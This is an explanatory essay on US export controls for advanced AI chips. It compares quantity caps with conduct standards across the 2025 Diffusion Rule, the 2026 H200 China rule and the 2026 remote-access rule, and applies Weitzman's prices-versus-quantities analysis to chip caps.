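# Quantity caps or conduct standards for limiting the spread of dangerous AI computing power

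## What does it mean to limit the spread of AI computing power?

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are government rules on who abroad may buy the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States, home of the leading chip designers, set its first such controls in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. A government can cap the number of chips that go to a place, or it can allow any number and regulate what people do with them there, including who guards the building, who rents the machines, and for what purpose. Pollution regulators face the same choice when they decide whether to limit the tonnes of smoke or prescribe the filter on the chimney.

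### What the chips do, and why their number matters

An advanced AI chip multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total, and repeats this very fast. Running an AI model takes a vast number of these steps. To train a model, developers feed it data and adjust its internal numbers, called "weights", until its outputs improve. They then run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which the industry calls inference. According to Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*, Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that trades accuracy for speed.

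That is still far too little to train a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips connected into a cluster that works as one machine. Buyers can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, so the speed of each chip matters less than one might expect. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that Chinese developers with free access to Nvidia's H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100 and one generation behind Nvidia's 2025 flagship, could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money.

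Chips remain useful after training ends. A developer with more of them can run more experiments, serve more users, let a model reason longer about each question, and run more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with roughly half going to research and training and half to running models for customers. One million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

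Governments fear what hostile people could do with such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, draws on a US intelligence assessment to list advanced military and intelligence applications, an easier path to weapons of mass destruction for non-experts, powerful offensive cyber operations, and mass surveillance. Its example is a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could give a non-expert protocols and troubleshooting advice for making a weapon. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued under the Trump administration, lists better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks appear on both administrations' lists.

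Rules on chips can only address harms that require a lot of chips. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4. A small, specialised and dangerous model could therefore be trained within any limit that left ordinary computing unrestricted.

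### Why governments can control chips at all

AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but governments have much less control over those than over chips. In an early paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained that this is because computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a very concentrated supply chain.

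AI computing power is detectable because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs correspondingly large amounts of power and cooling. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to assess a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They estimated that it had up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing and about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. But an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and satellite images don't show which models a data centre runs.

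Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two people cannot use the same slice of a chip's time, and nobody can download a chip. Ideas are harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Computing power is also quantifiable because chips come in whole units with published specifications. An inspector can count the chips and multiply by the computing power of each to get the total.

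Very few companies supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with influence over three or four firms can therefore influence nearly the whole market. China is building its own industry, but the Institute for Progress put its output of AI chips at only 1–2% of American production in 2026.

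### Caps, conduct standards and their neighbours

A **cap** limits how many chips, or how much computing power, a country, company or facility may receive or hold. For example, a cap might allow a country no more than 50,000 chips. A **conduct standard** governs how people secure and use chips, without limiting the number. It might allow an owner any number of chips if the owner guards the site, screens its customers and keeps military users out.

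The 2025 framework, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, combined quantity caps with conduct standards. It set a cap of around 50,000 chips through 2027 for most countries. A company that made verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security could get significantly more (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it still faced a cap. Pure conduct standards are rare in practice, but the analysis should start with them.

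A flat ban is a cap of zero. It is easier to check than any other cap because an inspector who finds one chip has found a violation and doesn't need to count the rest. In the 2025 framework, US policy came close to a flat ban for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, with a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence.

A limit on the power of a single chip restricts how fast each chip may be, but not how many a buyer can collect. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to fit within such limits. According to Institute for Progress figures, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it takes six or seven to match the raw speed of one H100. Using more chips is inconvenient and expensive for the buyer, but the limit doesn't cap their total computing power.

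A **price instrument** is a tax or fee on each chip, say $5,000, that lets buyers decide how many to buy. If demand is higher than the government expected, they buy more chips. Under a cap, the extra demand raises the price, and the number sold stays the same.

A fixed cap soon becomes a small share of the world's supply, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. An **indexed cap** instead moves with some other quantity. For example, it could be set at a fixed share of sales in the United States.

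### How to count chips of different speeds

If a cap counted boxes, every buyer would fill it with the fastest chips on sale. The US rules count **total processing performance** (TPP) instead. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers. For an H100 the sum is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

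The country cap in the 2025 framework was 790,000,000 TPP. Divide by 15,832 and the result is about 49,900 H100s, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) and most other commentary rounded to 50,000. The same division works for the rule now in force on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network, usually by renting them from a data centre in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. (For comparison, the line above which BIS puts a single chip in its most tightly controlled class is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100.)

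Researchers more often use the **H100-equivalent**, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents and TPP usually agree, but not always. Nvidia's GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 2.5 H100-equivalents. On 4-bit numbers it performs 15,000 trillion, and since BIS uses whichever format gives the highest TPP, the chip has a TPP of 60,000 and uses as much of a cap as 3.8 H100s. Both measures also ignore memory. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 moves data to and from memory 40% faster, and by Nvidia's figures it can run some models up to twice as fast. Jason Li's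 *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. A TPP cap would not have accounted for much of that difference.

### Cost and damage, one chip at a time

The sensible level for a cap depends on the effects of one more chip, which economists call "marginal" effects. **Marginal damage** is the expected harm added by one more chip. **Marginal cost**, here, is the value lost when the government holds back one more chip. That value is the seller's profit plus whatever a hospital, bank or laboratory abroad would have gained from using the chip. Buyers put their first chips to the most valuable uses, so holding back the last chip they want sacrifices less value than holding back the first.

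The table below has invented numbers for a country that wants 50,000 chips. All figures are dollars per chip.

| Chips in this block | Marginal cost of holding one back | Marginal damage, if constant | Marginal damage, if rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,001–20,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 7,000 |
| 20,001–30,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 |
| 30,001–40,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 |
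| 40,001–50,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 31,000 |

Damage is **convex** when each additional chip does more damage than the one before, as in the last column. A chip should be shipped if holding it back costs more than the damage it would do. The government should therefore allow 40,000 chips if damage is constant but only 30,000 if it is convex, even though shipping all 50,000 would do $750 million of damage in both cases.

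Suppose that it gets the number wrong and all 50,000 chips go. With constant damage, the mistake costs $50 million, because 10,000 chips each do $5,000 more harm than they were worth. With convex damage, it costs $220 million, nearly all of it from the last block. A firm number is attractive mainly because convex damage makes an overshoot expensive.

It is unclear which column is closer to the truth. BIS based its earlier controls on the finding that foreign militaries could use even small quantities of advanced chips, which would mean heavy damage starting with the first block. In its 2025 framework, BIS was concerned with quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, which would put the heavy damage further down the table.

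A conduct standard reduces the damage each chip does. Suppose guards and customer checks removed 80% of the harm from every chip. In the convex case, damage in the last block would fall from $31,000 to $6,200 a chip, below the $10,000 that each chip is worth. The government should then allow all 50,000 chips, as long as the guarding and checking cost less than $3,800 a chip. But if these measures removed only 20% of the harm, each chip in the last block would still do $24,800 of damage, and the government would still want to cap the number of chips. When is it better to limit the number of chips than to regulate the conduct of the people who hold them?

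## Which caps and conduct standards have governments tried?

Since January 2025 the United States has issued three rules on selling AI chips abroad or renting them out there. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, set caps for most countries. In January 2026 BIS made it possible for Nvidia to sell H200s to China, up to a share of its American sales. The rule of November 2026 deals mainly with data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. All three rules combine quantity limits with conduct standards, so each clause has to be classified separately.

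These caps and conduct standards all work through export licences. A licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets an exporter send particular goods to a particular buyer, and BIS announces in advance how its officials will judge each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, they approve the application unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant has an unusually good case. In case-by-case review, neither presumption applies. BIS can set a cap by presuming approval until a country's total reaches a set number and presuming denial after that.

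### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule gave each capped country the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to last three years, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A country that bought GB300s would have used up its allocation with about 13,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had enough computing power at the end of 2025 to fill the caps of 34 countries.

BIS set no cap for the countries it trusted most or those it trusted least. Buyers in 18 allied and partner economies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, needed no licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The more than 20 arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial at any volume.

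Small orders were exempt from the country caps. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS had universities, hospitals and research institutes in mind, but it did not limit the total per country, so thirty buyers each importing the maximum could bring in 51,000 H100s in a year without using any of the national allocation.

A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones.

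Companies that met security standards faced the loosest caps. A cloud company based in the United States or an allied country could apply to become a "validated end user" by meeting requirements on cyber security, physical security and staff screening. It could then build data centres in capped countries without using up those countries' allocations. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. These percentages are indexed caps, because the permitted amount grows with the company. A company based in a capped country could apply for a separate status that let it buy up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

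So BIS offered one compliant company more than six times what it allowed all of a country's ordinary buyers. Either its officials thought that guards, staff vetting and reporting removed most of the danger from a chip, or they thought companies would adopt these measures only for an offer that large. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), the obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, a year after the rule came out.

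BIS also used the rule to control the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. This clause restricts the export of what the chips produce, rather than capping chips or setting conduct standards for them. The reasoning is that guarding the chips achieves little if anyone can copy the finished model.

BIS said the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors and to give countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to large clusters. Its critics mostly objected to the caps. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The European Commission complained, with some justification, that the rule split the single market. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, and Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, had a cap.

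In May 2025, days before most companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, and it promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule had also written some older BIS guidance into law, so for the next eighteen months companies didn't know which parts of the rule still applied. BIS didn't remove most of the text until November 2026. In the meantime, the administration negotiated with some governments one at a time, most prominently in the Gulf.

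The Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect, so no country reached its cap. The rule shows how a government might design a system of caps and what objections to expect, but it provides no evidence on whether the caps would have held.

### The H200 rule for China

Until January 2026, applications to sell chips as fast as the H200 to Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial. Donald Trump discussed Chinese purchases of American chips with Xi Jinping in October 2025. In December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, moved applications that meet a list of conditions from a presumption of denial to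 case-by-case review, so an exporter who satisfies every condition may still be refused.

#### The performance limit

Each chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is well under the limit, while the MI325X's published speed gives a TPP of about 20,900, just under it. The GB300's TPP of 60,000 is nearly three times the limit.

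An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the exporter or the customer. It may test a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. The testing helps enforce the performance limit but does not show BIS what Chinese customers do with the chips.

#### The cap

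For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, with both totals counted from the product's launch. For example, if American customers have received one million H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000. If Nvidia sells another 100,000 in the United States, the limit for China rises by 50,000.

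This is an indexed cap. Because it depends on cumulative American sales, it can never fall, but it stops growing once American buyers move on to a newer chip. Every product has its own allowance, so the total China can buy depends on how many products are eligible. A chip designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, would have no American sales and therefore an allowance of zero. How an indexed cap handles unexpected demand, compared with a fixed one, is a question of cost uncertainty.

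A second clause limits quantity without setting a number. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. This doesn't restrict the exporter when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage it could push Chinese sales to zero, whatever the 50% clause allows. BIS says it wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American ones and to keep American customers supplied, though only the first aim concerns what anyone in China might do with a chip.

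#### The conduct clauses

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes. It must obtain a description of how the Chinese customer will screen its clients to prevent barred parties from renting the chips remotely. If the customer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are based in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The customer may not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

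The H200 exporter must also describe the site's physical security, but BIS set no minimum. Officials decide whether the security is enough, whereas a company that wanted trusted status under the Diffusion Rule had to meet a defined baseline. BIS can therefore demand more from a riskier customer, but a buyer can't tell in advance what will pass. The whole list also depends on what the exporter learns from a customer in a country where American inspectors have little access.

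#### The price

The United States Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which makes it awkward to collect 25% of the proceeds from sales to China. The testing clause helps because chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and a separate presidential proclamation of January 2026 put a 25% tariff on such imports. The tariff is a price instrument, but it is a percentage of the chip's value, so it doesn't vary with the harm the chip might do.

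#### Objections and results

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce, and that it gives Chinese developers high-end chips they would not otherwise have. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes all sales of powerful chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replies that restrictions could help Huawei by protecting its home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

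The disagreement depends partly on whether a Chinese company that can't buy an H200 will get a Huawei chip instead. If it will, refusing the sale costs Nvidia money and prevents no harm. For now, most buyers seem unlikely to get a Huawei chip, because China makes so few AI chips of its own. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because the sales Nvidia loses today could pay for Huawei's factories later.

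BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, and it approved at least some of them. On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the latest quarter but had stopped shipping them. Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the following quarter.

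At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. China would then have received more computing power in three months than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical capped country in three years. The sum was only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the same quarter, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts at $107.6 billion.

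Nvidia stopped selling US-approved AI chips to China while the licensing policy was still in place. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) interpreted the announcement as a sign of doubt about the future of the arrangement between Washington and Beijing. The announcement came a week after Huang resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security changing Nvidia's market. A company under political pressure may sell fewer chips than a cap allows.

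### The remote-access rule

Neither rule did much to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries. A company that could not buy H100s could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS itself had allowed this by issuing an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, which it repeated in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert.

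The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give BIS clear authority over such rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill was partly a response to many people's belief that BIS had no such authority. BIS went ahead in November under the 2018 export control law, regulating the chips rather than the rental service. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Taking on such customers after the chips have arrived counts as a new transfer, so the data centre's operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved.

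"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or just 200 GB300s. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the TPP of "linked data centres", sites that share resources as a single system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them.

The 12 million TPP threshold is the point at which an operator needs a licence. BIS will review applications above it case by case and has given no upper limit. If officials refuse every application, the clause will work as a cap on how much each data centre, or linked group of them, can rent to Chinese companies. If they approve applications from operators with good controls, it will be mostly a conduct standard with an exemption for small users. The text allows either, and BIS has yet to make the licensing decisions that would settle which it is.

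Other parts of the rule regulate conduct. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social networks show, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat. A Chinese shopping site can rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to recommend shoes, but the data centre's operator needs a licence if the site wants to train a language model on the same chips.

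The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence for chips that an American-owned one there can import without a licence. BIS set no cap for the five countries, but it can refuse as many applications as it likes. It also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

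Chip manufacturers must already presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. BIS has now reduced the number of ways designers in countries that need a licence can overcome that presumption. This helps enforce the older performance limits on single chips.

The rule calls all of these chips "SI semiconductors". SI stands for "Super Intelligence" and here means the same as AI, though the term usually refers to AI far more capable than people. BIS explains in a footnote that Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it. An "advanced SI model" in a US document from late 2026 is what the H200 rule would have called an advanced AI model.

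BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 without waiting for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

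Huang had resigned only days before. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the rule to fears, heightened by his resignation, that Chinese users were renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Some senators thought the government had been far too slow. At a hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for years (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

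Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably ask how BIS can now treat the same arrangement as a problem. The commercial effects may also be large. The news item *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the research firm of that name has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure is only two weeks old and includes delays, some of which will end when BIS starts to grant licences.

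The table sorts the main clauses of each rule by instrument.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | H200 rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | January 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 | In force; Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Applies to | Most countries | China and Macau | Data centres anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau; chip shipments to five more countries |
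| Cap | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, double with a government agreement; indexed caps for trusted companies | 50% of US shipments of the same product since launch; no delay to US orders | None stated; licence needed above 12 million TPP |
| Chip-performance limit | No new limit | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, with laboratory tests | No new limit; stricter presumptions for chip factories |
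| Conduct standard | Security requirements in exchange for larger allowances | Customer screening, lists of remote users, a description of site security, limits on sharing model weights | Checks on customers' ownership; exemption for recommender systems |
| Price instrument | None | Separate 25% tariff | None |
| Main objections | Insults allies, burdens companies, helps foreign competitors | Gives China more high-end chips, hard to enforce | Doubtful treatment of past deals, lost cloud business |

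## When is it better to fix a quantity than to set a price?

American chip rules work mostly through caps and conditions. Only the H200 policy also came with a charge, the 25% tariff, though many economists would have started with one. They worked out when a cap is the right tool by comparing it with a tax. That comparison leaves out conduct standards, but it is still the place to begin because it isolates what a government gains and gives up by fixing a quantity.

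The comparison goes back to *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by Martin Weitzman, an economist then at MIT. Weitzman observed that economists tend to prefer prices while most other people prefer direct orders, and he thought neither side had a general argument. He pointed out that private companies almost never use internal prices to steer their own divisions. Ford and General Motors had run limited trials and gone back to ordinary planning.

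### Weitzman's theorem

If a government has perfect knowledge, it makes no difference whether it sets a cap or a fee. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country's buyers want 50,000 chips. The first chip is worth $50,000 more to them than its price, and each further chip is worth $1 less. If the 30,000th chip does $20,000 of damage and is worth that same amount above its price, then 30,000 is the right number. The government can cap sales at 30,000, or it can charge a fee of $20,000 a chip and buyers will stop at 30,000 on their own.

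Now suppose there are even odds that every chip turns out to be worth $10,000 more or $10,000 less than the government expected. Under the cap, sales stay at 30,000 and the value of the last chip sold rises to $30,000 or falls to $10,000. Under the fee, the last chip sold is always worth $20,000 and sales rise to 40,000 or fall to 20,000. Uncertainty about the value of chips therefore affects marginal cost under a cap and sales volume under a fee.

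Which is better depends on how quickly damage climbs as more chips go out.

| Demand | Chips sold under the cap | Chips sold under the fee | Fee's gain over the cap if each chip does $0.50 more damage than the last | Fee's gain over the cap if each chip does $1.50 more damage than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 higher than expected | 30,000 | 40,000 | +$25 million | −$25 million |
| $10,000 lower than expected | 30,000 | 20,000 | +$25 million | −$25 million |

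When demand is high, the fee lets through 10,000 more chips than the cap would, worth $250 million to their buyers. If damage rises slowly as chips are added, those chips do $225 million of harm and the country is better off with them. If damage rises fast, they do $275 million of harm and the country is worse off. When demand is low, the fee holds back 10,000 chips that the cap would have let through, and it again does better than the cap if damage rises slowly and worse if it rises fast.

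Weitzman's general version uses two curves. He wrote about desirable things such as clean air, so for chips q is the number held back. C(q) is the cost of holding them back, in lost profit and lost use, and B(q) is the benefit, which is the damage avoided. C′ and B′ are the cost and benefit of holding back one more chip, and C″ and B″ are the rates at which C′ and B′ change as q grows. C″ is positive because each further chip held back is one that somebody values more. B″ is negative when damage is convex, because the first chips held back would have done the most harm.

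Let q₀ be the number that looks best in advance. At q₀ the expected marginal cost and the expected marginal benefit are equal; call that amount c. Near q₀, Weitzman treats both marginal curves as straight lines:

C′(q) = c + α + C″ × (q − q₀)

B′(q) = c + β + B″ × (q − q₀)

Here α is the government's error about costs and β is its error about benefits. Both average zero, and he assumes they are unrelated. The variance of α, written σ², is the average of its square.

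If the government fixes the quantity, buyers go without q₀ chips whatever α turns out to be. If it sets a price, the best fee is c, and buyers give up chips until the next one is worth more to them than the fee. They stop where α + C″ × (q − q₀) = 0, which means

q = q₀ − α/C″.

When chips are more valuable than expected, buyers give up fewer of them. Compared with q₀, this saves them cα/C″ + α²/(2C″) in cost. It also adds damage of cα/C″ + αβ/C″ − B″α²/(2C″²). Subtract the damage from the saving, and the terms in c cancel:

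net gain from the price = α²/(2C″) + B″α²/(2C″²) − αβ/C″.

The last step is to average over all the errors the government might make. The average of α² is σ², and the average of αβ is zero because the errors are unrelated. That leaves what Weitzman called the comparative advantage of prices over quantities:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

Δ is the expected gain, in dollars, from setting a price instead of a quantity. Since σ² and C″² are positive, Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″. Fixing a quantity is therefore better when benefits curve more than costs, and setting a price is better when costs curve more. The variance σ² affects only the size of Δ, and if the government knows the costs exactly, σ² is zero and the two tools do equally well.

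Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. If the government orders every airline to supply a few planes, it wastes money, because some airlines will pull aircraft off far more valuable work. If it offers a price per flight, the cheapest planes come forward, but nobody knows in advance how many. Too few flights would be a disaster and extra flights would be useless, so the benefit curve bends very sharply (B″ is large in magnitude) and the order is the better choice despite the waste.

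### The slopes for chips

For chips, C″ is the slope of buyers' demand, s, which is how much less each further chip is worth. The curvature of damage, d, takes the place of −B″. The formula becomes

Δ = σ²(s − d)/(2s²).

In the example, σ² is 10,000 squared and s is 1, so there is a gain of $25 million when d is 0.5 and a loss of the same amount when d is 1.5, as in the table. Weitzman made the same substitution in a footnote about rationing petrol, where the area under each user's demand curve replaces cost.

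Because s² is in the denominator, a fee can go badly wrong when demand is flat. If d stays at 0.5 but each further chip is worth only $0.40 less than the last, an error of $10,000 about demand moves sales by 25,000 chips instead of 10,000, and the fee goes from $25 million better than the cap to $31 million worse. When demand is very steep, an error hardly moves sales, and the choice between a fee and a cap hardly matters. Weitzman concluded that planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities as protection against very bad mistakes.

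He added a result for a government that doesn't know how strongly buyers will respond to a price. The damage term is then multiplied by 1 + δ², where δ is the typical error in estimating the response, as a fraction of the expected response. With s at 1 and d at 0.8, a fee does better than a cap by $10 million if the government knows the response, but does worse once δ passes 50%. An error that large is plausible because the United States has almost no experience of charging for exported chips.

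Although the dangers of this technology are hard to measure, errors about damage drop out of the formula because buyers don't react to damage. Suppose every chip does $5,000 more harm than the government thought. Under a cap of 30,000 chips, total harm is then $150 million higher than expected. The fee lets through either 40,000 or 20,000 chips, which averages 30,000, so harm is also $150 million higher on average. Misjudging the height of the damage curve therefore hurts both tools equally. The slope of the curve, d, still affects which tool is better because it determines the sign of the formula.

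A chip cap sets only a maximum, whereas Weitzman's planner orders an exact amount. If demand had been $30,000 lower than expected, buyers would have wanted only 20,000 chips, and the cap of 30,000 would have had no effect.

### When demand and danger rise together

Weitzman assumed that surprises about cost and surprises about benefit are unrelated. In a footnote he dropped the assumption, and the term αβ/C″ no longer averages out. For chips the result is

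Δ = σ²(s − d)/(2s²) − σ_b²/s,

where σ_b² is the covariance between what a chip is worth to buyers and the harm it does. If the two rise together, σ_b² is positive and caps gain. Suppose each chip does $5,000 more damage than expected when demand is high and $5,000 less when demand is low. The covariance is 10,000 × 5,000, or 50 million, and the fee's advantage of $25 million in the slow-damage case becomes a loss of $25 million. Buyers under a fee take the most chips just when each chip is most dangerous.

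Stavins (1996) found in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* that, with plausible numbers, this effect can reverse a recommendation to use prices. He thought it was less likely to reverse a recommendation to use quantities.

For AI, whether a chip's benefits and dangers rise together depends on why demand has risen. A better training method makes a chip more useful to both a legitimate laboratory and a weapons programme, which favours a cap. Growing interest in AI-generated video would also raise demand, but most of the extra chips would go to harmless work, so the average chip would become less dangerous, which favours a fee. The first kind of surprise seems more worrying, since the harms that governments list come from more capable models.

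In climate policy, the older consensus favoured taxing carbon dioxide, as Weitzman (2018) summarises in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. The damage comes from the whole stock in the atmosphere, and a few years' emissions are a tiny fraction of it, so the damage curve for those years is almost flat. Karp and Traeger challenged that consensus in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*. As Stavins (2020) explains in *Future of US Carbon-Pricing Policy*, they reasoned that an invention that makes cutting emissions cheaper today also makes it cheaper later, so future governments will cut more, and a tonne emitted now will do less damage. Cost and damage therefore move together. In many of Karp and Traeger's simulations, the quantity limit performed better than the tax.

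One argument for prices is that when damage depends on an accumulated total, a single year's additions barely change that total, so each extra unit does about the same damage. This argument is much weaker for chips. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of everything ever sold. One year's exports can therefore change the total a great deal, and the damage from each extra unit need not stay the same.

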